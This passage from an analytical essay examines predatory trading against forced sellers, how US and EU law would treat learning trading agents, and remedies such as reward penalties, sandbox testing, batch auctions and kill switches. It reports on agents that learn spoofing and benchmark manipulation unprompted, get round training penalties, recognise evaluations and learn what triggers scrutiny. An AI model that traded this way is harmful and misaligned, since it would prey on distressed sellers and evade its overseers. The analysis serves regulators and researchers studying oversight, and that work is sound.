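In the earlier example, the fund owns one million shares and owes $80 million. Suppose its lender makes a margin call if equity drops below 15% of the position, and the fund must then sell enough shares to get back to 20%. The fund is safe at the current share price of $95 but would breach the limit below about $94.12. Every 100,000 shares sold lowers the price by $1. If the price slips to $94.10, the fund will have to sell about 250,000 shares, even before accounting for how its own sales lower the price.

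| Trader | US law | EU and UK law |
|---|---|---|
| An *observer* infers from public data that the fund is selling, and sells too | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| The fund's *broker* receives the order and sells first for itself | Unlawful for shares, harder to prove for currencies | Unlawful |
| A *raider* sells to push the price through $94.12 | Disputed | Probably unlawful |
| A *spoofer* displays sell orders it means to cancel | Unlawful | Unlawful |
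| Five *agents* sell together without communicating | Probably lawful | Uncertain |

The observer starts trading after the price has fallen below $94.12 on bad news and the fund has begun selling. It sells 50,000 shares alongside the fund and buys them back afterwards, earning $62,500 at the fund's expense. It deceives nobody and owes the fund no duty. Section 9(a)(2) doesn't fit well, because the observer's purpose is to profit from the fund's sale and the fund would have sold anyway. EU law generally lets traders act on their own analysis of public data.

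EU law's ban on orders that are likely to produce an abnormal price is awkward to apply here. The observer's sales make the price overshoot more, but the fund sells five times as many shares and pushes the price down much further, and nobody would call the fund a manipulator. To punish only the observer, a regulator would have to consider why the observer sold as well as the effect on the price.

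The fund's order is 25 times the usual size of a block, so Rule 5270 applies if the broker trades before the order becomes public. If the broker sells 50,000 shares first, it makes about $125,000. EU law treats a client's pending order as inside information when it could move the price significantly, so trading on it is insider dealing. The same rules apply whether an employee or a learning agent exploits the order. A broker that let its agent train on clients' orders and then trade for the broker's own account would find it hard to show that the trades were unrelated to the orders.

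Currency markets have no equivalent of the FINRA rule, and US prosecutors have struggled there. WilmerHale discusses the case of Mark Johnson, a bank's former head of currency trading, whose client wanted to buy about £2.25 billion at the price set at 3 p.m. Johnson's desk bought pounds in advance, including £1.2 billion in the last six minutes, and the price hit its high for the day at exactly 3 p.m. The bank made about $7 million. A jury convicted Johnson of wire fraud in 2017, but an appeal court overturned the conviction in 2025, after the Supreme Court had rejected the main legal theory behind it. The appeal court thought the alternative theory, that Johnson had misused the client's information, was very weak because the bank had disclaimed any duty of trust.

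Dealers say that buying in advance, known as pre-hedging, can protect the client as well as themselves, and the law firm WilmerHale agrees that it can when done properly. But it also says that the distinction between pre-hedging and front-running is hard to define and that prosecutors may continue to struggle with such cases. Another 2025 ruling requires prosecutors in wire-fraud cases to show that the confidential information had commercial value to its owner. They could easily show this for a forced seller, since keeping the sale secret was worth 32 to the fund in the 8-share example.

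The raider starts selling when the price is $95 and the fund is still safe. It sells 90,000 shares at an average of $94.55, and the price drops to $94.10, which triggers the fund's margin call. The fund sells 250,000 shares, which takes the price to $91.60. The raider then buys back its shares at an average of $92.05 and makes $225,000.

Section 9(a)(2) seems to describe this, since the raider moved the price to make someone else sell. A court might object that the lender's contract, not the raider, induced the sale. Under section 10(b), the raider could rely on GFL in one court but might lose under Set Capital in another. Under either section, the raider will argue, as Mulheren's lawyers did, that it had an ordinary reason to trade, such as disliking the company or expecting the price to fall.

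The arithmetic helps test that excuse. If the lender's limit had been 14%, the fund would have been safe down to about $93.02, and the raider would have bought back at the price it sold for and lost its trading costs. A trade that is profitable only if it causes the margin call is good evidence that the trader wanted to cause it. Few human raiders leave such clear evidence, although the Hyperliquid traders who openly recruited others to liquidate a rival's position came close.

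**The spoofer** displays orders to sell 300,000 shares, other buyers lower or withdraw their bids, and the price falls to $94.10 without the spoofer selling anything. It then cancels the orders and buys when the fund sells. US law explicitly bans spoofing in futures markets, and the SEC has brought similar cases over shares under its general powers. The evidence has to distinguish the spoofer from a market maker, which also cancels most of its orders, usually because the price has moved.

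In the first criminal spoofing case, against the futures trader Michael Coscia, the programmer who wrote the trading software testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act as decoys. Reinforcement learners in simulated markets have discovered spoofing on their own when it was profitable, so a learning agent may place and cancel the same kind of orders without anyone having asked for decoys. Its designer would then have no such request to testify about.

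Five agents from different firms each sell 18,000 shares. Alone, each would move the price by only 18 cents, but together they push it down to $94.10 and cause the margin call. US competition law requires an agreement, and firms that act alike because they foresee each other's behavior haven't made one. Under section 9(a)(2), a court would need to find the forbidden purpose in each firm separately. Brunnermeier notes the same difficulty in schemes that inflate a price, where many traders coordinate without communicating and none is large enough to stand out as the manipulator.

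The Market Abuse Regulation does not require proof of intent, but it is still hard to apply when each agent's orders are small enough to look like an ordinary sale. A regulator would have to decide whether a sale that is harmless by itself becomes manipulation because four unconnected agents made the same one.

### An agent that learned to move a benchmark

The legal scholars Michael Barr and Gabriel Rauterberg and the computer scientists Megan Shearer and Michael Wellman have used a learning agent to argue that laws based on intent will fail. In their experiment, a trader holds a portfolio whose value depends on a benchmark, a published price calculated from trades in a simulated market. The trader can profit from moving the benchmark even if the trades that move it lose money. Real benchmarks have been manipulated too, as in the LIBOR interest-rate scandal, although banks there submitted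 false estimates and didn't need to trade.

Suppose a trader's portfolio gains $1,000 for every $1 rise in the benchmark. The trader buys ten shares for 50 cents more than each is worth, losing $5. If the purchases raise the benchmark by 2 cents, the portfolio gains $20, for a net profit of $15. An agent would learn to avoid these purchases if its reward counted only its share trading, but to make them if its reward also included the portfolio.

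In the simulated market of *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022), a deep reinforcement learner learned to move the benchmark without being told to manipulate anything. The paper compared it with manipulators that follow simple fixed rules. The other traders also used simple rules and had no stake in the benchmark. When someone manipulated the benchmark, both the manipulator and the other traders as a group earned less in the market itself. The manipulator's gain on its portfolio was large enough to raise their combined profit, but that total excludes the corresponding loss to whoever held the other side of the portfolio.

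Barr and colleagues argue that manipulation can happen without a manipulator whom the law would recognise. The firm lawfully asked the agent to make a profit, and the agent chose the trades, but courts have no settled way to attribute a purpose to a learning agent. If the offence requires intent, a victim may prove every trade and still lose the case.

The experiment supports the claim that a manipulative strategy can appear without an instruction. Someone may still be to blame, because someone decided to include the portfolio in the agent's reward and to let the agent trade in the market that sets the benchmark. A bank would hesitate to give a human trader that combination, and a manager who gives it to an agent takes an obvious risk. The experiment also doesn't test predation, because the benchmark contract existed from the start and no other trader could default. In the raider's case,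 the fund's loan agreement, like the benchmark contract, turns a small change in price into a large payment, but an agent would have to discover that link for itself.

The argument is strongest for the spoofing ban, the older test of commodity manipulation and most criminal offences. It is weak for article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation and for Rule 5270, which don't require intent. Where recklessness is enough, liability depends on what the firm knew about its agent, and firms can usually say what they knew.

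The CFTC used recklessness this way in the London whale case. On one day in February 2012, JPMorgan sold more than $7 billion of credit insurance. The CFTC said that selling so much so quickly recklessly disregarded the market's reliance on legitimate supply and demand, and it did not have to show that the bank wanted an artificial price. JPMorgan paid $100 million to settle the case in 2013, so no court tested the theory. If the theory is sound, it could apply to a firm that used a trading agent even though the agent had pushed prices through margin limits in a simulator.

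### Judging the outcome, or the firm

Goldstein thinks regulators may have to change their approach to collusion and manipulation. They have looked for evidence of communication or intent because they assumed that people could hardly coordinate without it. The learning agents in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulations coordinated without either. Goldstein thinks the case for change is even stronger for manipulation than for collusion, because manipulation makes markets less stable, but does not say what the new rule should be.

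Brunnermeier goes further, though only on collusion, and suggests that the law could reverse the burden of proof and attach liability to outcomes. A regulator would show that the market behaved as if traders had colluded, and the firms would have to prove that they hadn't. Brunnermeier does not propose this for predation, but a similar rule might require a firm to justify its trades whenever it sold before or during a forced sale, the price overshot, and the firm bought back at a profit.

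The opposing view is that existing law already holds someone responsible, since a program cannot own a firm's profits or hold its licence. Brunnermeier agrees that organisations remain accountable for the AI systems they build or use, even when those systems are opaque. US regulators can penalise a broker for poor supervision without proving that anyone meant to manipulate. In the UK, named senior managers answer for their part of a business and can face penalties if they didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. The Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it planned no extra rules for AI and would rely on frameworks like this one.

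Penalizing the firm makes practical sense whichever view is right. A human trader fears dismissal or prosecution, but as Brunnermeier points out, an AI system responds only to its objective, training, constraints and information. A fine therefore affects the system's behavior only if it leads the firm to change the system. Requiring a person to approve large trades would also provide someone to hold legally responsible, but Brunnermeier doubts that it would restore control, since a person who can't understand a trade approves it blindly.

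A rule based on outcomes would catch many innocent trades, because they often look like predation. Suppose 1,000 firms sell during forced sales and buy back later, and 20 of them are predators. A screen that catches 90% of the predators and wrongly flags 5% of the other firms would accuse 18 predators and 49 innocent firms. Nearly three-quarters of the accused would be innocent, and with the burden of proof reversed, they would have to show why their programs sold. A firm with an opaque agent might be unable to do so, even if the agent had only reacted to bad news.

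Some of those 49 might have been helping the seller. In the oil-fund study, many accounts sold before the fund's monthly trades and bought while it was selling, and Bessembinder and colleagues concluded that they were supplying liquidity. An outcome rule that treated this pattern as suspicious would discourage buyers, and the forced seller would get a worse price. The regulator could instead require proof that the trader had reduced the seller's proceeds. That would protect helpful traders, but the proof would depend on an estimate of what the seller would have received without the trader, which nobody can observe in a real market.

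DRW would also have been at risk, because it clearly moved an official price and collected money as a result. Yet the judge found that DRW had understood the contract's value better than its counterparties had.

Holding firms responsible for their conduct leads to fewer mistakes of this kind, because a firm that tested and watched its agent properly has a defence. A firm can still be judged unfairly in hindsight, since a warning that looked trivial in the test results may look decisive after a fund has failed. The more serious weakness is that some harm goes unpunished. If a careful firm's agent still learns to prey on a fund, the firm has a defence and the fund bears the loss.

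For a single raider, choosing between the two approaches may be less necessary than the debate implies. Courts already infer intent from circumstances, and a program can be rerun under changed conditions in a way that a person can't. Investigators with access to the agent could rerun it in a simulator with the lender's limit set at 14% instead of 15%. If it sold 90,000 shares in one case and none in the other, it was trading on the limit. That result would defeat the excuse that the agent sold simply because the stock looked overvalued, though it wouldn't prove that a manager wanted the fund to fail. It would also show what the firm could have found by running the same test.

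The five small sellers remain the hardest case. Each firm might supervise its agent well and see nothing wrong, so making each firm responsible for its own agent wouldn't cover the harm. An outcome rule would cover it, but parallel selling also happens whenever bad news arrives, so false accusations would be most common here. Asking what each firm caused doesn't help much either. With five sellers, removing any one of them leaves the price at $94.28 and saves the fund, so each of them caused the margin call. If a sixth agent sells another 18,000 shares, the fund fails no matter which one is removed, so no single firm's sales made a difference.

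## Ways to constrain predation, and how well each would work

If five unconnected agents push a fund past its lender's limit, the fund may have nobody to sue, and even a successful case comes after the fund has sold. Other remedies try to prevent predation or make it unprofitable. Firms can change how they train and restrict their agents, regulators and exchanges can change how a market works, and funds can make themselves harder to prey on.

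### Changing what the agent learns

A learning agent preys on a forced seller because the trade raises its reward. In the 8-share example, preying leaves the rival 32 better off than waiting, or 4 for each share it sells alongside the fund. For each of those shares, the agent's designer could subtract a penalty from its reward. A penalty above 4 would make selling all 8 worse than waiting. The agent might still sell a few at the start, when selling is most profitable, and it would take a penalty of 8 to stop it completely.

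The penalty exists only in the agent's training, so it takes no money from the forced seller, but it can also deter honest sales. Suppose the agent learns during the forced sale that the company has lost a customer and that each share is worth 3 less. It would normally sell, but the penalty of 4 outweighs the saving of 3, so it keeps the shares and the price takes longer to reflect the news.

The agent may also find a way around the penalty. If it can predict the forced sale, it can sell before the fund starts, which avoids a penalty on shares sold alongside the fund and doubles the gain to 64. Brunnermeier describes a similar problem with value-at-risk, a common measure of likely losses that ignores the size of rarer, larger losses. An agent that must keep value-at-risk low may find trades that look safe but occasionally lose very large amounts.

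A designer could instead make the agent count the seller's losses as its own. This would be one way to include public policy goals in agents' objectives, a possibility Breeden has raised. If w is the weight on the seller's money, preying is worth 32 − 32w to the agent, and buying 2 shares during the sale is worth −8 + 8w. When w is 1, both are worth zero, the same as waiting, because the money only moves from one trader to the other. The agent stops preying only if it values the seller's money more than its own. A regulator might justify such a weight by the harm a collapse does to lenders and other investors, but few firms would adopt it voluntarily.

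Hall suggests training agents on the regulator's or exchange's rulebook. The idea comes from a 2022 paper by the AI company Anthropic, in which a neural network learned to follow a written "constitution". Anthropic reported that this reduced harmful behavior and improved the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness. Firms would have to repeat the training, because new training can erase what a network learned earlier. They would also have to update it whenever the agent's behavior departed from the intent of the rules, and test whether the agent valued compliance or had only learned to avoid getting caught.

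An agent that followed the rulebook perfectly could still sell alongside a distressed fund, because a trader who infers the fund's sales from public data probably breaks no rule. Rulebook training is more useful against spoofing and the misuse of clients' orders. It also suits language models better than Q-learning agents, because a Q-learner can't read and its designer would have to turn each rule into a penalty or a forbidden action.

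Brunnermeier proposes leaving the agent's objective incomplete, so that it would treat its stated reward as evidence of what people want and would try to infer the rest from how regulators and central banks behave. Suppose the agent assigns a 30% chance to regulators objecting to a predatory trade, and values the trade at 32 if they don't object and −100 if they do. Going ahead without asking is worth 0.7 × 32 − 0.3 × 100 = −7.6. Asking first is worth 0.7 × 32 = 22.4, because the agent then trades only if the answer is yes. An agent that is certain that profit is its whole objective has no reason to ask.

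This works only if somebody can give an informed answer before the forced sale ends. If regulators have rarely punished anyone for selling alongside a distressed fund, the agent may also reasonably but wrongly infer that they don't mind. Brunnermeier warns in the same paper that agents can learn which transactions trigger scrutiny, which would help an agent that wants to avoid it.

Supervisors could check agents' objectives as they already vet the internal models that banks use to measure credit risk. But a trading firm may not be able to tell them much about its agent. According to 凤凰网, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that UK financial firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. The figures cover all of finance, and a firm that builds its own trading agent would know more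 about it.

### Limits and tests

A firm can also restrict what an agent does, whatever it has learned. An execution program whose job is to buy 2 shares does not need permission to sell, so removing that permission has little downside and rules out the predatory strategy completely. A market maker or portfolio manager has to both buy and sell, so the firm cannot impose the same ban on it.

Hall wants every such agent to have a stop-loss limit. A limit protects the firm from an erratic program but is a poor defence against predation. The loss limit of 60 that stops the predator in the two-step example would also stop an agent that only held its shares. The limit also acts late, because the predator has sold 6 of its 8 shares by the time it has lost 60.

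Before using an agent, a firm could test it in what Hall calls a multi-agent sandbox, a simulated market that contains other learning agents. Testers would have to search deliberately for conditions that produce bad behavior, because a small change in input can cause a large change in a neural network's output. In one experiment, an image classifier mistook a panda for a gibbon after researchers altered the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Hall asks whether an equally small change in prices could turn a trading agent's signal from "buy" to "strong sell".

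Rare behavior takes many tests to find. An agent that preys in 1% of forced sales has a 37% chance of getting through 100 of them without preying and about a 5% chance of getting through 300, which a simulator can easily run. An agent that recognizes the test is harder to deal with. Brunnermeier points out that if a model can distinguish an evaluation from real use, a pass gives weaker assurance about what it will do afterwards.

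A firm also doesn't have its rivals' agents, so its sandbox could miss the case in which five small sellers together bring down a fund. A regulator could run a shared sandbox and require firms to submit their agents to it. Firms would object to handing over valuable software. The regulator would also have to repeat the tests regularly, because agents can change one another's behavior as they learn.

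### What the Bank of England is testing

The Bank of England has begun to simulate AI agents in markets, though it has concentrated on herding. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that Breeden, in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, rejected the committee's accusation that the Bank was taking a "wait-and-see" approach and said that the Bank was using scenario analysis and simulations.

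The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and Germany's Bundesbank began a simulation in June. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which portfolio managers based on language models make decisions alongside others that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to know what makes the agents' decisions more or less alike. They also aim to study amplification under stress and ways to shape the agents' behavior.

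The project could show whether many agents sell at once when a shock arrives. To test for predation, the researchers would also have to include a forced seller and follow each agent until after the sale.

The Bank has been less definite about kill switches. In 2024 Hall wanted each firm's managers to be able to shut down their own trading program. In June 2026 Breeden raised the possibility of a market-wide guardrail that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, but presented it as a question for research. Popowicz (2026), in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, reported that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, had called for a kill switch for AI.

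In October the Bank of England was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector (Claims Journal, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*, 2026). The following month its Financial Policy Committee said that safeguards should develop as firms give agents more authority and independence. The committee considered the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited so far, Business Quarter reports. It recognised that agents could put pressure on liquidity even if each one worked as its owner intended. Hall told MPs in 2025 that if the Bank found a problem, it would tend to raise it with the firms first and then with regulators (Commons).

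### Charging for every trade

A charge on each share traded would raise the predator's trading costs. In the 8-share example, a charge above 2 per share cancels the gain from selling all 8 shares, but the rival can still profit by selling fewer at full speed at the start of the forced sale. The table shows the rival's best choice under each charge and what the forced seller has left after paying the charge on its own 8 shares.

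| Charge per share | Shares the predator sells | Predator's gain over waiting | Seller's loss to the predator | Charge the seller pays | Seller is left with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 32 | 32 | 0 | 864 |
| 1 | 6 | 18 | 30 | 8 | 858 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 16 | 856 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 24 | 858 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 864 |

The charge never helps the seller. A charge of 4 per share ends predation, but the seller pays 32 in charges, the same amount it would have lost to the predator. Exempting forced sellers would let the seller keep the full 896, but someone would have to verify that the sale was forced, quickly enough for the seller to meet its margin call.

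The charge of 4 is so large because the example exaggerates price impact. In the distressed sales that Barbon and colleagues studied, prices fell by an average of 0.83% over five days. By the same formula, a charge of roughly 0.2% per trade would cancel the average gain from selling alongside a distressed fund and buying back. Britain already taxes share purchases at 0.5%, but many traders avoid the tax by using derivatives. A charge also discourages traders whose buying would have limited the price fall, since a dealer who buys from the fund and later resells the shares pays it twice.

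### Batch auctions and coarser data

On most exchanges, orders trade one after another as they arrive. In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a set time and fills them all at one price. Brunnermeier and Pedersen's single auction, which keeps the predator out, is the extreme case.

Suppose the whole forced sale in the 8-share example takes place in one batch, and the rival's later purchases in another. If the rival preys, 16 shares go on sale together and the price is 100. The rival receives 800, then pays 1,100 for 10 shares at 110, a net cost of 300. If it waits, it pays 220 for 2 shares. Preying now costs 80 more than waiting.

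The advantage disappears if the forced sale takes many batches. The next table assumes that the rival divides its own sales evenly among those batches and buys back over the same number of batches.

| Batches in the forced sale | Net cost of preying | Net cost of waiting | Gain from preying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300.0 | 220.0 | −80.0 |
| 2 | 243.0 | 219.0 | −24.0 |
| 4 | 214.5 | 218.5 | 4.0 |
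| 10 | 197.4 | 218.2 | 20.8 |
| Continuous trading | 186.0 | 218.0 | 32.0 |

With only two batches, the rival can already make 3 by selling 2 shares in the first and none in the second. How well batching works therefore depends on how long each batch is relative to the forced sale. Proposals for frequent batch auctions usually involve intervals of a second or less, which are meant to stop races between fast traders. Intervals that short would make almost no difference to a fund that takes a day to sell. Even one auction a day would leave the rival a gain of about 10 if the sale lasted five days, and the sales in Barbon and colleagues' study lasted at least that long.

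Even a single large batch gets the fund 864, the same as under predation, unless the batch attracts buyers. For instance, if the rival bought its 2 shares in the same batch, the price would be 110 and the fund would get 880, at no extra cost to the rival.

Brunnermeier recommends frequent batch auctions for another purpose, to disrupt collusion. Random clearing times and less detailed public data would do the same. Colluding traders have to notice quickly when one of them cheats, and all three measures make cheating harder to trace and retaliation slower. They could help a forced seller who faces several predators. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's three-trader market, two predators who agreed not to buy back early would cost the seller about 22 more than two who competed.

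Coarser data may not be enough to restore competition, because Dou and colleagues' agents earned excess profits even when prices were too noisy for them to punish cheats. Brunnermeier would also require firms to use different kinds of AI. He cites research by Anand and colleagues in which Q-learning agents coordinated more than language models did. A regulator would then have to decide how different two programs need to be.

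Publishing less data may also deter potential buyers, because they cannot see that the selling is temporary. The fund's lender and brokers would still know about the forced sale, so publishing less could increase the advantage of those best placed to prey on the fund.

### Halts, kill switches and separate venues

Circuit breakers pause trading when the price falls too far. Brunnermeier credits them with containing flash crashes, because a pause gives people time to work out what has happened and gives slower investors time to come in and buy. But an agent can learn a published threshold. Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it, and their selling can trigger it. Economists call this the magnet effect. Agents could also trigger a halt on purpose to shut out rivals, or take positions that will profit when trading resumes.

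Suppose trading in the 8-share example halts at 104, and the halt attracts enough new buyers for trading to resume at 110. If a rival tries to sell all 8 shares alongside the fund, the halt comes when each has sold 6. The rival has to buy back at 110 and ends up 2 worse off than if it had waited, while the fund receives 880. A rival that knows the threshold would stop just short of 4 shares. The price would then bottom out just above 104 without triggering a halt, and the rival would keep almost 24 of its usual profit of 32. If the halt attracted no new buyers, the fund would receive 864 even after a halt.

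A kill switch is more drastic. Brunnermeier warns that switching off AI trading abruptly would interrupt hedges, set off margin calls and remove much of the market's liquidity, since algorithmic market makers supply most of it. Brunnermeier calls the switch an illusion because authorities may not dare to use it once a market depends on these programs. Using it could also remove the forced seller's buyers along with the predator. If half the buyers in the 8-share example disappeared, λ would double, the fund's own sale would push the price from 116 to 100, and the fund would receive 864 even without a predator.

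A switch that shuts off a single firm's program does less damage because other firms keep trading. But the firm has to notice that its agent is misbehaving, which is hard during a forced sale because a predator's account then looks much like that of any investor cutting its losses.

Brunnermeier prefers to divide the market in advance into one venue for slow, simple orders and another for fast trading dominated by AI. If the fast venue failed, people could keep trading in the slow one and would still have the skills to do so. Authorities could then shut down the AI venue more safely and let essential trading move to the slow one.

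This arrangement makes trading thinner on ordinary days. A fund that sold on a venue with half the buyers would again get 864, so it would gain nothing by escaping the predator. The slow venue would still have predators, since the floor traders who bought ahead of PI7's customers in 1998 were people trading in a pit.

### Making funds harder to prey on

A fund that borrows less is less likely to become a forced seller. In the earlier margin-call example, any fall in the price put the fund in breach of its lender's requirement. If it had borrowed $60 million instead of $80 million, the price would have had to fall by 25% to cause a breach. Slightly more equity can be enough to defeat a raid, as it would have been in the two-trader version.

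Lower leverage protects a fund from both human and automated predators, and it works without proof of predation. It also guards against forced selling that involves no predator. In November 2026 the Bank of England said that hedge fund leverage was still high by historical standards, and that if funds cut it during severe stress, they could amplify market moves and pass losses to the banks that finance them.

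Borrowing less lowers a fund's profit in good years. With $60 million of debt, a 1% rise in the shares earns the fund 2.5% on its own money instead of 5%. Clients may leave for a rival that borrows more, so funds are unlikely to hold enough equity unless lenders or regulators insist. If the rules made every fund borrow less, other funds would also have less money to buy from one in trouble.

Keeping positions confidential makes predation riskier. In the 8-share example, a rival has to be right about the forced sale more than 20% of the time to profit, and secrecy might push its accuracy below that. Secrecy has to cover the brokers too, and an agent may still recognise heavy selling from public prices. Secrecy can also hide dangerous borrowing. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, several banks discovered that they had all been financing huge positions in the same few shares.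 Funds could avoid that problem without helping rivals by reporting their positions privately to a supervisor.

Once a fund has failed, its lender or clearing house can auction the whole portfolio instead of selling it piece by piece. Predators then have no drawn-out sale to trade against. But the organiser has to show bidders what is for sale, and the losing bidders can trade against the winner. Inviting fewer bidders means fewer people see the portfolio, but it also weakens competition. In 2018 Nasdaq Clearing auctioned a failed power trader's positions to only four bidders, and the loss used up about €107 million of the other members' default fund. Some clearing houses encourage members to bid well by covering losses first with the money of those who bid badly. An auction can only find spare capacity that already exists. In the 8-share example, the only healthy trader has room for 2 more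 shares.

A fund can announce its sale at little expense, but the theory of sunshine trading suggests that doing so is risky when there are only a few large rivals. According to Schöneborn's figures, sellers in all three of his markets do better with very many informed rivals than with just one. So if one rival already knows about the sale, the fund should probably tell everyone, provided the announcement reaches many traders with money to spare.

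A central bank can lend to the fund or buy what it has to sell. If it lends before the sale begins, predators have no forced sale to exploit. The private rescue of LTCM had the same aim. But funds may take bigger risks if they expect help, and Brunnermeier fears that agents could engineer a crisis to get it. He therefore argues that central banks should follow simple, strict rules, and that where they want to stay unpredictable, they should randomize within announced limits, because agents would work out any hidden pattern.

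Randomizing the timing helps only partly in the earlier example, where a central bank buys 5 shares if the price falls to 100. The rival gains an extra 50 if it buys back before the central bank buys, and nothing extra if it buys back afterward. If each order is equally likely, the expected extra gain falls to 25, and causing the intervention is still profitable. A central bank that always bought immediately would remove the extra gain, but it would have no time to find out whether the fund was short of cash or insolvent.

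### Telling a predator from an informed seller

Many of these remedies require someone to recognise predation. Penalties in training can use a simulator's perfect knowledge to do this, but that knowledge isn't available in a live market, either for rules that treat predators differently or for outcome-based liability.

An informed seller, who has learned bad news about the company and expects its shares to be worth permanently less, may sell at the same time as a predator. Buying the shares back afterwards suggests predation, but an informed seller may do that too. Suppose the news means the shares will settle at 105 instead of 110. A trader who sold because of the news would sensibly buy again if the forced sale pushed the price down to 98.

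The difference is what each would have done without the forced seller. Nobody can observe that directly in a single sale, but a supervisor could look for it across many. For each trader i, it could estimate

Sᵢ(t) = aᵢ + bᵢF(t) + cᵢN(t) + error

S is the number of shares the trader sells in episode t, F is 1 during a forced sale and 0 otherwise, and N is how far the price has fallen once everything has settled. N stands in for bad news, so b measures how much more the trader sells when someone else is being forced to sell.

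Such a test needs a lot of data. If a trader's sales typically vary by 20 shares from one episode to the next, and it sells 8 more when preying, the supervisor needs about 50 forced sales and 50 other price falls before the difference is twice its standard error. A firm that retrains its agent every month might have changed it many times by then. The test also misses a trader that preys once on a very large fund.

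The supervisor would need every order and trade, with the identity of the client behind it. The records would have to cover futures, options and other derivatives as well as shares, since a predator can sell one and buy back another. Lenders and clearing houses would have to supply the time and size of each margin call, which most researchers have lacked. Brokers' messages and client lists would help show who knew about the sale.

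For a learning agent, the firm would also have to keep the exact version that traded, its reward function and the information it received, so that investigators could rerun it without the forced seller. Asking a language model why it sold is not a substitute for rerunning it. Brunnermeier points out that a model's explanation is another output and may not describe what caused the decision, so investigators should check it by changing the inputs.

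Supervisors may need AI of their own to make use of so much data. Breeden suggests that agents could help monitor markets, perhaps with a "digital twin" of the financial system that simulates how its participants interact. Brunnermeier would go further and keep any AI model or AI-based financial product off the market until the supervisor had a more capable model. That would be difficult when supervisors get their models from the same companies as the firms they oversee.

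A complete, current record of margin calls would also be very valuable to a predator. Supervisors could lower the risk of a leak by collecting the records only after each sale had ended, but then they could not intervene during the sale.
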